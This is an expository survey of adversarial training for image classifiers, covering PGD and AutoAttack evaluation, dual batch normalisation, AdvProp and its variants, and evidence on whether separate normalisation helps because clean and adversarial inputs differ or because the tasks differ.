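# Detecting adversarial inputs at test time in adversarially trained networks

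## What are adversarial inputs, and how does adversarial training use them?

An adversarial input is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which generates such inputs during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and one way to reduce the loss is to give the network separate parts for altered and unaltered inputs. However, images arrive unlabelled when the network is in use, so a system with this design must either detect which ones are altered or classify them without that information.

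### Clean inputs, adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

A clean input is one that nobody has altered in order to mislead the network. It may still be blurred or badly lit. The formal definition of an adversarial input, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give it, starts from an image $x$ that the network correctly assigns to class $y$. Write $f_k(z)$ for the score the network gives to class $k$ on an image $z$. Then $z$ is an adversarial input for $x$ if it is a valid image and

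$$\arg\max_k f_k(z) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ on the distance $d$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition would not be useful without this limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

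A common budget for small images is 8/255. Digital images usually store the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change each stored number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. This limit, a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ distance, applies to each number separately, and the attacker may change all of them at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such numbers.

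Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy should be reported with the attack used, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial version of an image even when one exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst change within the budget.

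### How attackers search, and how strict the test is

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. It starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether an increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value one small step in the harmful direction. If a value has gone past the budget, PGD puts it back at the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection" in the name. Then it repeats the procedure:

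$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\left( x^{(t)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{(t)}} L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\right)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, $\eta$ the step size, $B(x,\epsilon)$ the set of images within the budget $\epsilon$ of $x$, and $\Pi$ the projection onto that set. A number after "PGD" is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten steps.

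Taking more gradient steps makes an attack stronger, up to a point. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does.

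The conjecture turned out to overstate the robustness of many networks. Croce and Hein attributed PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size, whose value strongly affects the result, and partly to the cross-entropy loss that most researchers use with it. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero and can round to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions, so its accuracy under PGD rises even though it is as easy to fool as before.

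AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so vanishing gradients do not hinder it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so the ensemble is at least as strict as its strongest attack.

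Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while one later variant of adversarial training fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. PGD still overestimates the robustness of recent networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same training method. Robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially for a new kind of defence.

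AutoAttack is also limited because it treats every network alike. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by agreed limits such as the budget. If the defence includes a detector, the attacker takes that into account too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tailored to its target.

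k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that makes gradients uninformative, illustrates the difference. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. The public leaderboard RobustBench now lists 7.40% after a longer search, and reports that an adaptive evaluation of the same defence in a different network left 0.16%. The leaderboard's paper, *RobustBench*, invites outside researchers to contribute adaptive evaluations so that new defences do not become tuned to AutoAttack.

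### Adversarial training and what it costs

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and their labels $y$. Training alternates between the two halves of this min-max objective. For each mini-batch (a small group of training images), PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for perturbations that raise the current network's loss. An ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so each weight update took about eight gradient computations, compared with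 one in ordinary training.

In this form the network trains on adversarial inputs only. Hybrid adversarial training puts clean inputs into the loss too:

$$L_{\text{hybrid}} = \alpha\, L(f_\theta(x), y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between ordinary training ($\alpha = 1$) and purely adversarial training ($\alpha = 0$). Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trace the mixed form to 2015 work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues and adopt the same value, $\alpha = 0.5$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, instead attach their weight $\lambda$ to the adversarial term, so their $\lambda$ equals $1-\alpha$. Other objectives, such as TRADES, change the form of the loss to strike a different balance.

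Training on a mix of clean and adversarial inputs can appear to give both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy when the robustness test is weak. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained a mid-sized image classifier, ResNet-18, with the hybrid loss at $\alpha = 0.5$ and a budget of 8/255. It reached 88.06% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 49.75% under PGD-10 but only 7.03% under AutoAttack.

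Networks that do withstand AutoAttack are less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, whose newest entries date from 2024, and found 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a closely related architecture. The best models do better than this average. For WideResNet-28-10, a widely used architecture, RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. The most robust adversarially trained version, trained with 20 million synthetic images, reaches 92.16% and 67.73%. Its clean accuracy is less than three points lower, but an attacker can still make it misclassify about a quarter of the test images it would otherwise classify correctly.

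Adversarial training has drawbacks partly because its task is harder than that of ordinary training. A robust classifier has to put each training image, and every image within the perturbation budget around it, on the correct side of a boundary. This takes a more complicated boundary than classifying the training images alone. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks that learned well from clean images assigned every input to the same class when trained with PGD.

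### Measures for telling the two kinds apart

A network might avoid some of this drawback by using different parts for clean and adversarial inputs, if a detector could correctly identify which kind each input was. A detector gives each input a score for how likely it is to be adversarial and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

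AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice. A false-positive rate of 5% means 500 false alarms in every 10,000 clean images, which may far exceed the number of real attacks when attacks are rare. AUROC does not show how many adversarial inputs the detector would catch at a stricter threshold.

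### Batch normalisation

The parts that researchers most often duplicate for the two kinds of input are batch normalisation layers. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced these layers to speed up training by keeping the numbers that flow between a network's layers, the activations, in a stable range. In an image network, the layer handles each channel (the output of one learned filter) separately. It transforms an activation $a$ as follows:

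$$\hat a = \gamma \cdot \frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta .$$

The constant $c$ only prevents division by zero. Many papers write it as $\epsilon$, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.

The layer measures the normalisation statistics, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, from the activations that pass through it. Training adjusts the affine parameters, the scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$, by gradient descent like any other weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added these parameters because standardisation alone would restrict what the layer can represent. With suitable values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the layer can restore the original activations.

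During training, the layer computes the statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from each mini-batch, so its output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The layer also keeps running averages of these statistics and uses them at test time, when the output depends on the image alone.

The statistics can change a channel's output substantially even when the weights stay the same. Suppose a channel has the activations 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a mini-batch, with $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The mean and variance are both 5, so the activation 8 becomes about 3.7. If the stored averages for the mean and variance are both 4, the same activation becomes 5 at test time.

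Under the hybrid loss, a mini-batch can contain both clean images and their adversarial versions. An ordinary batch normalisation layer then computes one mean and one variance over all the images and learns one scale and one offset for them. Dual batch normalisation uses separate layers for the clean and adversarial images.

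## How do networks with separate normalisation for clean and adversarial inputs work?

The case for separate layers began with an unexpected result on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and then attacked it with 2,000 steps of PGD. It classified 20.9% of the attacked images correctly. When they trained it without the clean images, its accuracy under the same attack rose to 39.2%.

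The budget was 16/255, twice the usual value for CIFAR-10. The attack was also targeted, which means it changed the pixels of each image to make the network choose a particular class, picked at random. An untargeted attack usually succeeds more often because any wrong class counts, such as a similar breed of dog. These percentages are therefore not comparable with robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

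### The two-domain hypothesis

The network trained on both clean and adversarial images was weaker only under long attacks. Against 10 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 56.2%, slightly higher than the 52.5% of the network trained on adversarial images alone. But its accuracy kept falling as the attack went on, while the other network's levelled off after about 500 steps. With 40% of the clean images removed from training, robust accuracy was 15.3%, lower than with all of them, but with 80% removed it was 32.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.0% with all the clean images to 62.3% with none.

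To explain this, Xie and Yuille proposed that "clean images and adversarial images are drawn from two different domains", meaning that the natural images in a dataset and their adversarial versions may come from different distributions. Their reasons were that earlier work had found that adversarial images produce noisier activations inside a network, and that several groups had trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of image apart. A batch normalisation layer estimates its statistics across many images, so they argued that mixing two distributions would give it poor estimates and keep the network from learning one representation for both.

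A small example shows what a shared layer does to such a mixture. Suppose that in one channel the clean activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and the adversarial ones have mean 1 and variance 3. For equal numbers of each, the layer computes

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_c+\mu_a}{2} = 0.5, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2}{4} = 2.25 ,$$

where the subscripts $c$ and $a$ stand for clean and adversarial. After standardisation the clean activations have mean −0.33 and standard deviation 0.67, and the adversarial ones have mean 0.33 and standard deviation 1.15. Neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the layer is supposed to produce. Two separate layers would give both groups those values. Whether this mismatch is the real cause of the lost robustness is something that later researchers dispute.

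### Training with two sets of layers

Xie and Yuille took their remedy from AdvProp, a training method that Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, designed for a different purpose. Its designers kept the network's original layers for clean images and called the added ones, for adversarial images, auxiliary layers. One training step in AdvProp goes as follows:

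1. Take a mini-batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Switch the network to the auxiliary layers and run PGD on it, which gives an adversarial version of each image.
3. Run the clean mini-batch through the network with the original layers, and the adversarial mini-batch through it with the auxiliary layers. Compute a loss for each.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights to lower the sum.

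Write $\theta$ for the weights that both kinds of image share, and $\phi_c$ and $\phi_a$ for the contents of the clean and adversarial normalisation layers. The loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is then

$$L\big(f_{\theta,\phi_c}(x),y\big) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta,\phi_a}(x+\delta),y\big) .$$

This loss is the hybrid loss with equal weights, except that it uses two sets of normalisation layers. Because $\phi_a$ appears inside the maximum, PGD searches for perturbed inputs that the robust branch misclassifies, and the robust branch then trains on them. An attack through the clean layers would find inputs that the clean branch misclassifies, but the robust branch might classify them easily.

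Each of the two normalisation layers stores its own mean, variance, scale and offset for each channel. It computes the means and variances only from the mini-batches that pass through it, and its scale and offset are trained only on the loss from those mini-batches. The rest of the network, including the convolutional filters and the final layer that scores the classes, is shared and learns from both losses. Because the filters hold most of the weights, duplicating the normalisation layers takes little extra memory. In EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, it adds about 0.5% to the number of parameters.

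ResNet-152 trained with two sets of normalisation layers reached 79.3% clean accuracy through the clean branch, slightly above the 78.9% it reached when trained only on clean images. Through the robust branch, it reached 38.3% accuracy against the 2,000-step targeted attack at 16/255, close to the 39.2% it reached when trained only on adversarial images. The table gives Xie and Yuille's results for four ways of training the network.

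| Training images and normalisation | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, ordinary batch normalisation | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only, ordinary batch normalisation | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |
| Both kinds, dual batch normalisation, robust branch | 64.4% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 38.8% | 38.3% |
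| Both kinds, group normalisation | 67.5% | 52.1% | 41.9% | 39.5% | 39.0% |

The robust branch classifies only 64.4% of clean images correctly, about 15 percentage points fewer than the clean branch. The network therefore achieves high accuracy on both clean and adversarial images only if each image goes through the right branch, and Xie and Yuille noted that nobody knows the right branch at test time.

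The two sets of layers stored different statistics. In 20 randomly chosen channels from one part of the network, adversarial images produced larger means and variances than clean images, even though both passed through the same filters.

Another of their experiments helps to explain why the filters can be shared. They took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch normalisation layers on clean images for a few epochs (passes through the training set). Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. When they took a network trained on clean images and retrained its normalisation layers on adversarial images, robust accuracy was 0%. Filters trained on adversarial images are therefore useful for clean images too, but retraining the normalisation layers cannot make filters trained on clean images robust.

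The last row of the table weakens the case for two branches. A single-path network with group normalisation was as robust as the robust branch and three points more accurate on clean images. Group normalisation computes its statistics from each image separately, so clean and adversarial images never mix in one estimate. The result supports the idea that batch normalisation caused the problem, but it also shows that separate layers are not the only solution.

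Batch normalisation also caused a smaller problem, unrelated to mixing clean and adversarial images. Even in the network trained only on adversarial images, mini-batch variances still differed from the stored averages late in training, so the layers behaved differently at test time than in training. Using the stored averages during the last ten epochs of training raised that network's robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%, and the robust branch's from 38.3% to 39.9%.

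Xie and Yuille also reported that ordinary batch normalisation coped with both clean and adversarial images on ImageNet when the perturbation budget was 8/255, and they cited similar findings on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggested that the two domains are closer together in these cases. However, the CIFAR-10 findings predate AutoAttack, and the ResNet-18 that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained with the hybrid loss lost most of its apparent robustness under that attack.

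### AdvProp and accuracy on ordinary images

AdvProp uses the same structure to improve accuracy on clean images. It adds adversarial images to the training data to keep the network from overfitting, which is fitting details of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. After training, Xie and colleagues discard the auxiliary layers and send every image through the clean branch. AdvProp therefore does not have to identify the input type, but it loses the layers trained on adversarial images.

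They used small perturbation budgets, from 1/255 to 4/255, with one to five steps of PGD. They tested the method on EfficientNets, a family of classifiers ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. The test images came from ImageNet and from ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The ImageNet-C score is an error relative to that of AlexNet, an early network, so lower is better.

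| Network | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary training | ImageNet accuracy, AdvProp | ImageNet-C error, ordinary training | ImageNet-C error, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 70.7 | 66.2 |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 62.9 | 57.8 |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.3% | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 62.3 | 56.2 |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 60.6 | 53.6 |
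| B7 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 59.4 | 52.9 |

The gains on ordinary photographs are small, especially for small networks. They are also slightly overstated, because the table reports each network's best result from four budgets, chosen on the same images used to measure accuracy. B0 did best with a budget of 1/255, and at 4/255 it reached 77.1%, less than with ordinary training. The gains on altered or unusual images are larger. B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images keep the shapes of objects but lose their texture. A still larger network, B8, rose from 84.8% to 85.5% on ImageNet, a record in 2019 for training without extra data.

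With ordinary batch normalisation, training on the same mixture lowered the clean accuracy of ResNets with 50 to 200 layers by 1.4 to 3.2 points compared with ordinary training. AdvProp, which normalises clean and adversarial inputs separately, raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points. In the largest EfficientNet, B7, the separation made little difference on ordinary photographs, where accuracy was 85.1% with one set of normalisation layers and 85.2% with two. On ImageNet-C, using two sets reduced the error from 56.0 to 52.9.

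Xie and colleagues suggested that larger networks are better at learning one representation for both clean and adversarial images. To test this, they ran clean images through the auxiliary layers. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower than with the main layers in B0 and 1.9 points lower in B7. The smaller gap in B7 fits their explanation, though larger networks also made fewer errors overall.

The method extends to more than two sets of normalisation layers. Xie and colleagues' fine-grained AdvProp uses one set for clean images, a second for images altered by AutoAugment (a collection of automatic changes such as rotation and shearing), and a third for adversarial images. This raised B0's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9% but did not improve B6 or B7.

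### Cheaper versions and other kinds of training image

If ordinary training takes one unit of computation per image, AdvProp with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+2$: one for the clean image, $K$ for generating the adversarial one and one for training on it. Five attack steps therefore require about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) reduced the computation to that of ordinary training. It used one attack step, made adversarial versions of only 20% of the images, and also used the attack's gradient computation to update the weights. It cut the number of epochs from 105 to 87 to offset the remaining extra computation.

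The lower-compute version of AdvProp kept part of the benefit. With it, ResNet-50 reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training and 77.0% for full AdvProp. Its error on ImageNet-C was 56.4, compared with 58.5 for ordinary training and 52.0 for full AdvProp. Running full AdvProp for a seventh of the usual time gave only 66.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

Batch normalisation caused two of the problems that Mei and colleagues had to solve. The first was that the auxiliary layers received only a fifth of the images, so they changed more slowly than the rest of the network. Accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point unless the training procedure enlarged these layers' updates. The second problem arose when the attack and the training step used statistics from the same mini-batch. Training accuracy then reached 88.0% on adversarial images but only 73.3% on clean ones,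 although adversarial images should be harder. The shared statistics had leaked information between the images. Shuffling the adversarial images between processors, so that each was standardised alongside different images, stopped the leak.

Other variants don't use adversarial images. *MixProp* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the auxiliary layers blends of two training images, which take almost no compute to make. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, an 18-layer network reached 78.05% accuracy with MixProp, 75.68% with ordinary training and 75.06% with AdvProp, so AdvProp reduced accuracy there. Training on blended images with a single set of normalisation layers gave 77.54%, so using separate layers added about half a point. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, AdvProp beat MixProp with a 50-layer network, 86.18% to 85.64%, but did worse with an 18-layer one.

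Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, asked whether strong data augmentation, which distorts training images to make them more varied, also benefits from its own normalisation layers. They sent strongly distorted images through the auxiliary layers and tested the network through the main ones. When the main layers received unaltered images, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with a single set of layers and strong distortion throughout, even though the test images were also unaltered. They suspected overfitting. When they instead blanked out a patch of each image sent through the main layers, accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.3%. Most of this gain came from the milder images, since the same images with a single set of layers gave 96.1%. Separating only the means and variances did not improve on 96.1%, and the remaining 0.2 points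 required separate scales and offsets as well.

Separation made a much larger difference when Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, combined strong augmentation with adversarial training. Their network has one set of normalisation layers for images with simple changes, such as cropping and flipping, and another for images with strong changes to colour, contrast and shape. A clean image and its adversarial version go through the same set. On CIFAR-10, replacing the two sets with one lowered robust accuracy from 51.81% to 43.57% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. *DAT* (2024) describes a similar split between original images and versions recombined in the frequency domain, and also keeps each adversarial image in the same group as its source. Neither method requires identifying test inputs as clean or adversarial.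 The training augmentations are not used at test time, so the layers for simply altered or original images can handle every input.

### Use of the design in recent work

The ImageNet results of 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers have clean accuracies of 50% to 84% and robust accuracies of 26% to 64% under AutoAttack at 4/255. One of the best uses Swin-L, a transformer, and reaches 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy can't be compared directly with that of Xie and Yuille's robust branch because the perturbation budget is smaller, but its clean accuracy is close to that of their clean branch. Transformers also usually normalise each image on its own, so they have no batch statistics to split between clean and adversarial inputs.

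Some convolutional networks still use separate layers. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) uses them only during training, then classifies all inputs through the robust branch. Its loss also trains the network to represent an image and its adversarial version similarly. With the basic form of this loss, separate layers raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 from 41.17% to 47.31% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy from 86.25% to 87.13%. The budget was 8/255, so separate layers can help even under the milder conditions that Xie and Yuille had listed as exceptions.

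*SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the original split between clean and adversarial images. It trains one large network that contains several narrower ones, so that devices with little memory can run a smaller version. At each normalisation point, every width has its own pair of clean and adversarial layers, a design taken from the 2020 method OATS. *SOLAR* adds a separate output layer for each width, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7.71 points. This was measured with only seven steps of PGD, which is a weak test.

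By November 2026, separate normalisation had also been applied beyond adversarial inputs. *UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026) trained one ResNet-34 on five image datasets, from handwritten digits to natural photographs, with separate normalisation and output layers for each dataset. The network takes up 86.71 MB, compared with 428.30 MB for five separate networks, and is more accurate on average. Every input needs a label stating which dataset it belongs to. A user who chooses the task can supply that label, but an attacker has no reason to label an image as adversarial.

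## Does separation help because the inputs differ or because the tasks differ?

Dual batch normalisation gives clean and adversarial images separate means and variances, and also separate scales and offsets. Xie and Yuille attributed the gain in robustness to the separate means and variances. Xie and colleagues had given the same reason for AdvProp's higher accuracy on clean images, arguing that batch normalisation assumes that all the images in a mini-batch come from similar distributions. Zhang and colleagues later proposed a different reason, the two-task hypothesis, in which classifying clean images accurately and withstanding attacks make conflicting demands on the shared weights, so the network needs some trainable parameters for each task.

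If the two-domain explanation is right, separate means and variances should be enough to restore robustness, and layers that normalise each image on its own should not need separating. If the two-task explanation is right, separate trainable parameters should help almost anywhere in the network, including in networks without batch normalisation.

### Shared statistics with separate scales and offsets

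Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the hybrid loss and a budget of 4/255. With ordinary batch normalisation, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training. With dual batch normalisation, it stayed above 34%. They also trained a version in which clean and adversarial images shared means and variances but had separate scales and offsets. This version matched full dual batch normalisation in both clean and robust accuracy.

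This result shows that separate statistics are unnecessary, but it does not show that mixing them is harmless. A separate scale and offset can correct for badly estimated statistics. Suppose a layer that handles only adversarial images has mean $\mu_a$, standard deviation $\sigma_a$, scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$, and a shared layer has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Leaving out the small constant $c$, the shared layer gives exactly the same output for an activation $z$ if its scale and offset for adversarial images are $\gamma'$ and $\beta'$:

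$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}+\beta \;=\; \gamma'\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta', \qquad \gamma'=\gamma\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_a}, \quad \beta'=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mu-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}.$$

In the earlier example, the adversarial activations had mean 1 and variance 3, and the mixture had mean 0.5 and variance 2.25. After the shared standardisation, a scale of 0.87 and an offset of −0.29 give the adversarial activations mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reverse does not work, because with separate statistics but one shared scale and offset, the data alone determine how the two transformations differ, and training cannot adjust that difference.

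Normalisation layers that don't use batch statistics, such as group normalisation and layer normalisation, give a better test. Layer normalisation computes one mean and one variance from all the channels of an image. Rebuffi and colleagues found that ResNet-50 lost its robustness with either kind of layer when clean and adversarial images shared all parameters. The two-domain explanation does not account for this loss. Using separate scales and offsets for clean and adversarial images brought both versions up to the level of dual batch normalisation.

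The result contradicts Xie and Yuille's finding that a group-normalised network with a single path was as robust as their robust branch. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger, untargeted attack, which revealed weaknesses that Xie and Yuille's targeted attack had missed. Training may also have contributed to the difference, since Rebuffi and colleagues used two steps of PGD per image and Xie and Yuille used 30. When Xie and Yuille varied the settings of a related training method, strengthening the training attack improved accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD more than any other change.

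The version with shared statistics also had one advantage unrelated to the question. Its robust branch used the stored averages throughout training, so it behaved the same way in training as at test time. A similar change improved Xie and Yuille's robust branch by 1.6 points, which is far too little to explain the difference between almost zero and 34%.

### Two branches that differ in 768 numbers

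Rebuffi and colleagues next looked for the smallest part of a network they needed to duplicate. They used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. It cuts an image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across the tokens over many layers. It also processes a classification token, a learned list of 768 numbers that is the same for every image. In the variant they used, the final classifier reads only the patch tokens, so the classification token can affect the result only through its influence on the patch tokens.

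The table shows ImageNet results at a budget of 4/255, with robust accuracy measured under 40 steps of PGD. For networks with a duplicated part, clean accuracy is measured on the clean branch and robust accuracy on the robust branch.

| Training | Duplicated part | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | None | 0 | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | None | 0 | 76.88% | 56.19% |
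| Both kinds | None | 0 | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both kinds | Layer that turns patches into tokens | 591,000 | 83.51% | 50.69% |
| Both kinds | Numbers marking each patch's position | 151,000 | 83.65% | 49.99% |
| Both kinds | Scales and offsets of layer normalisation | 38,000 | 83.63% | 50.02% |
| Both kinds | Classification token | 768 | 83.56% | 49.87% |

Neither the size nor the location of the duplicated part made much difference. Duplicating 591,000 parameters instead of 768 raised robust accuracy by less than one point. The transformer has no batch statistics to estimate wrongly, and the classification token is not part of a normalisation layer, so these results fit the two-task explanation much better. The classification tokens also make it easy to blend the two branches, which Rebuffi and colleagues did to create "adversarial model soups".

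Sharing the other parameters still left the robust branch about six points less robust than a network trained only on adversarial images. Lowering the weight of the clean loss from 0.5 to 0.4 narrowed the gap, raising clean accuracy to 83.76% and robust accuracy to 52.19%. Under a stronger test that combined AutoAttack with another attack, this network's robust branch reached 49.55% accuracy, compared with 54.15% for the network trained only on adversarial images.

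The fully shared transformer may also have lost all robustness because of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected this problem when they kept the separate classification tokens but trained with a one-step attack, and robust accuracy was also 0%. They described the failure of the fully shared network, trained with two steps, in the same terms, and found similar degenerate filters in all these networks. Separate parameters may therefore help partly by keeping a weak training attack effective. Rebuffi and colleagues offer no theory of why 768 parameters make such a large difference.

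### Separating the statistics or the affine parameters alone

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack, separating the statistics, the affine parameters, both or neither. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same attack budget in training and testing.

| Separate parts, and which set the test used | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
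|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| Both, adversarial set | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| Affine parameters, adversarial set | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Statistics, adversarial set | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |
| Statistics, clean set | 89.22% | 42.95% | 86.35% | 0.00% |

Separate affine parameters were enough at both budgets. Separate statistics did nearly as well at 8/255 but less than half as well at 16/255. This is hard to reconcile with the two-domain explanation. If a larger budget moves the two domains further apart, as Xie and Yuille had suggested, separate statistics should help more at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues attributed the weaker result to training being harder at that budget.

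The results at 8/255 do not fit the two-task explanation well either. Separate statistics add no trainable parameters, yet they raised robust accuracy from 7.03% to 42.96%. Mixing the statistics therefore does seem to harm robustness at the smaller budget, even if separate affine parameters can compensate. A weak test such as PGD-10 would have hidden these differences, because every network in the table scored between 49% and 52% under it at 8/255.

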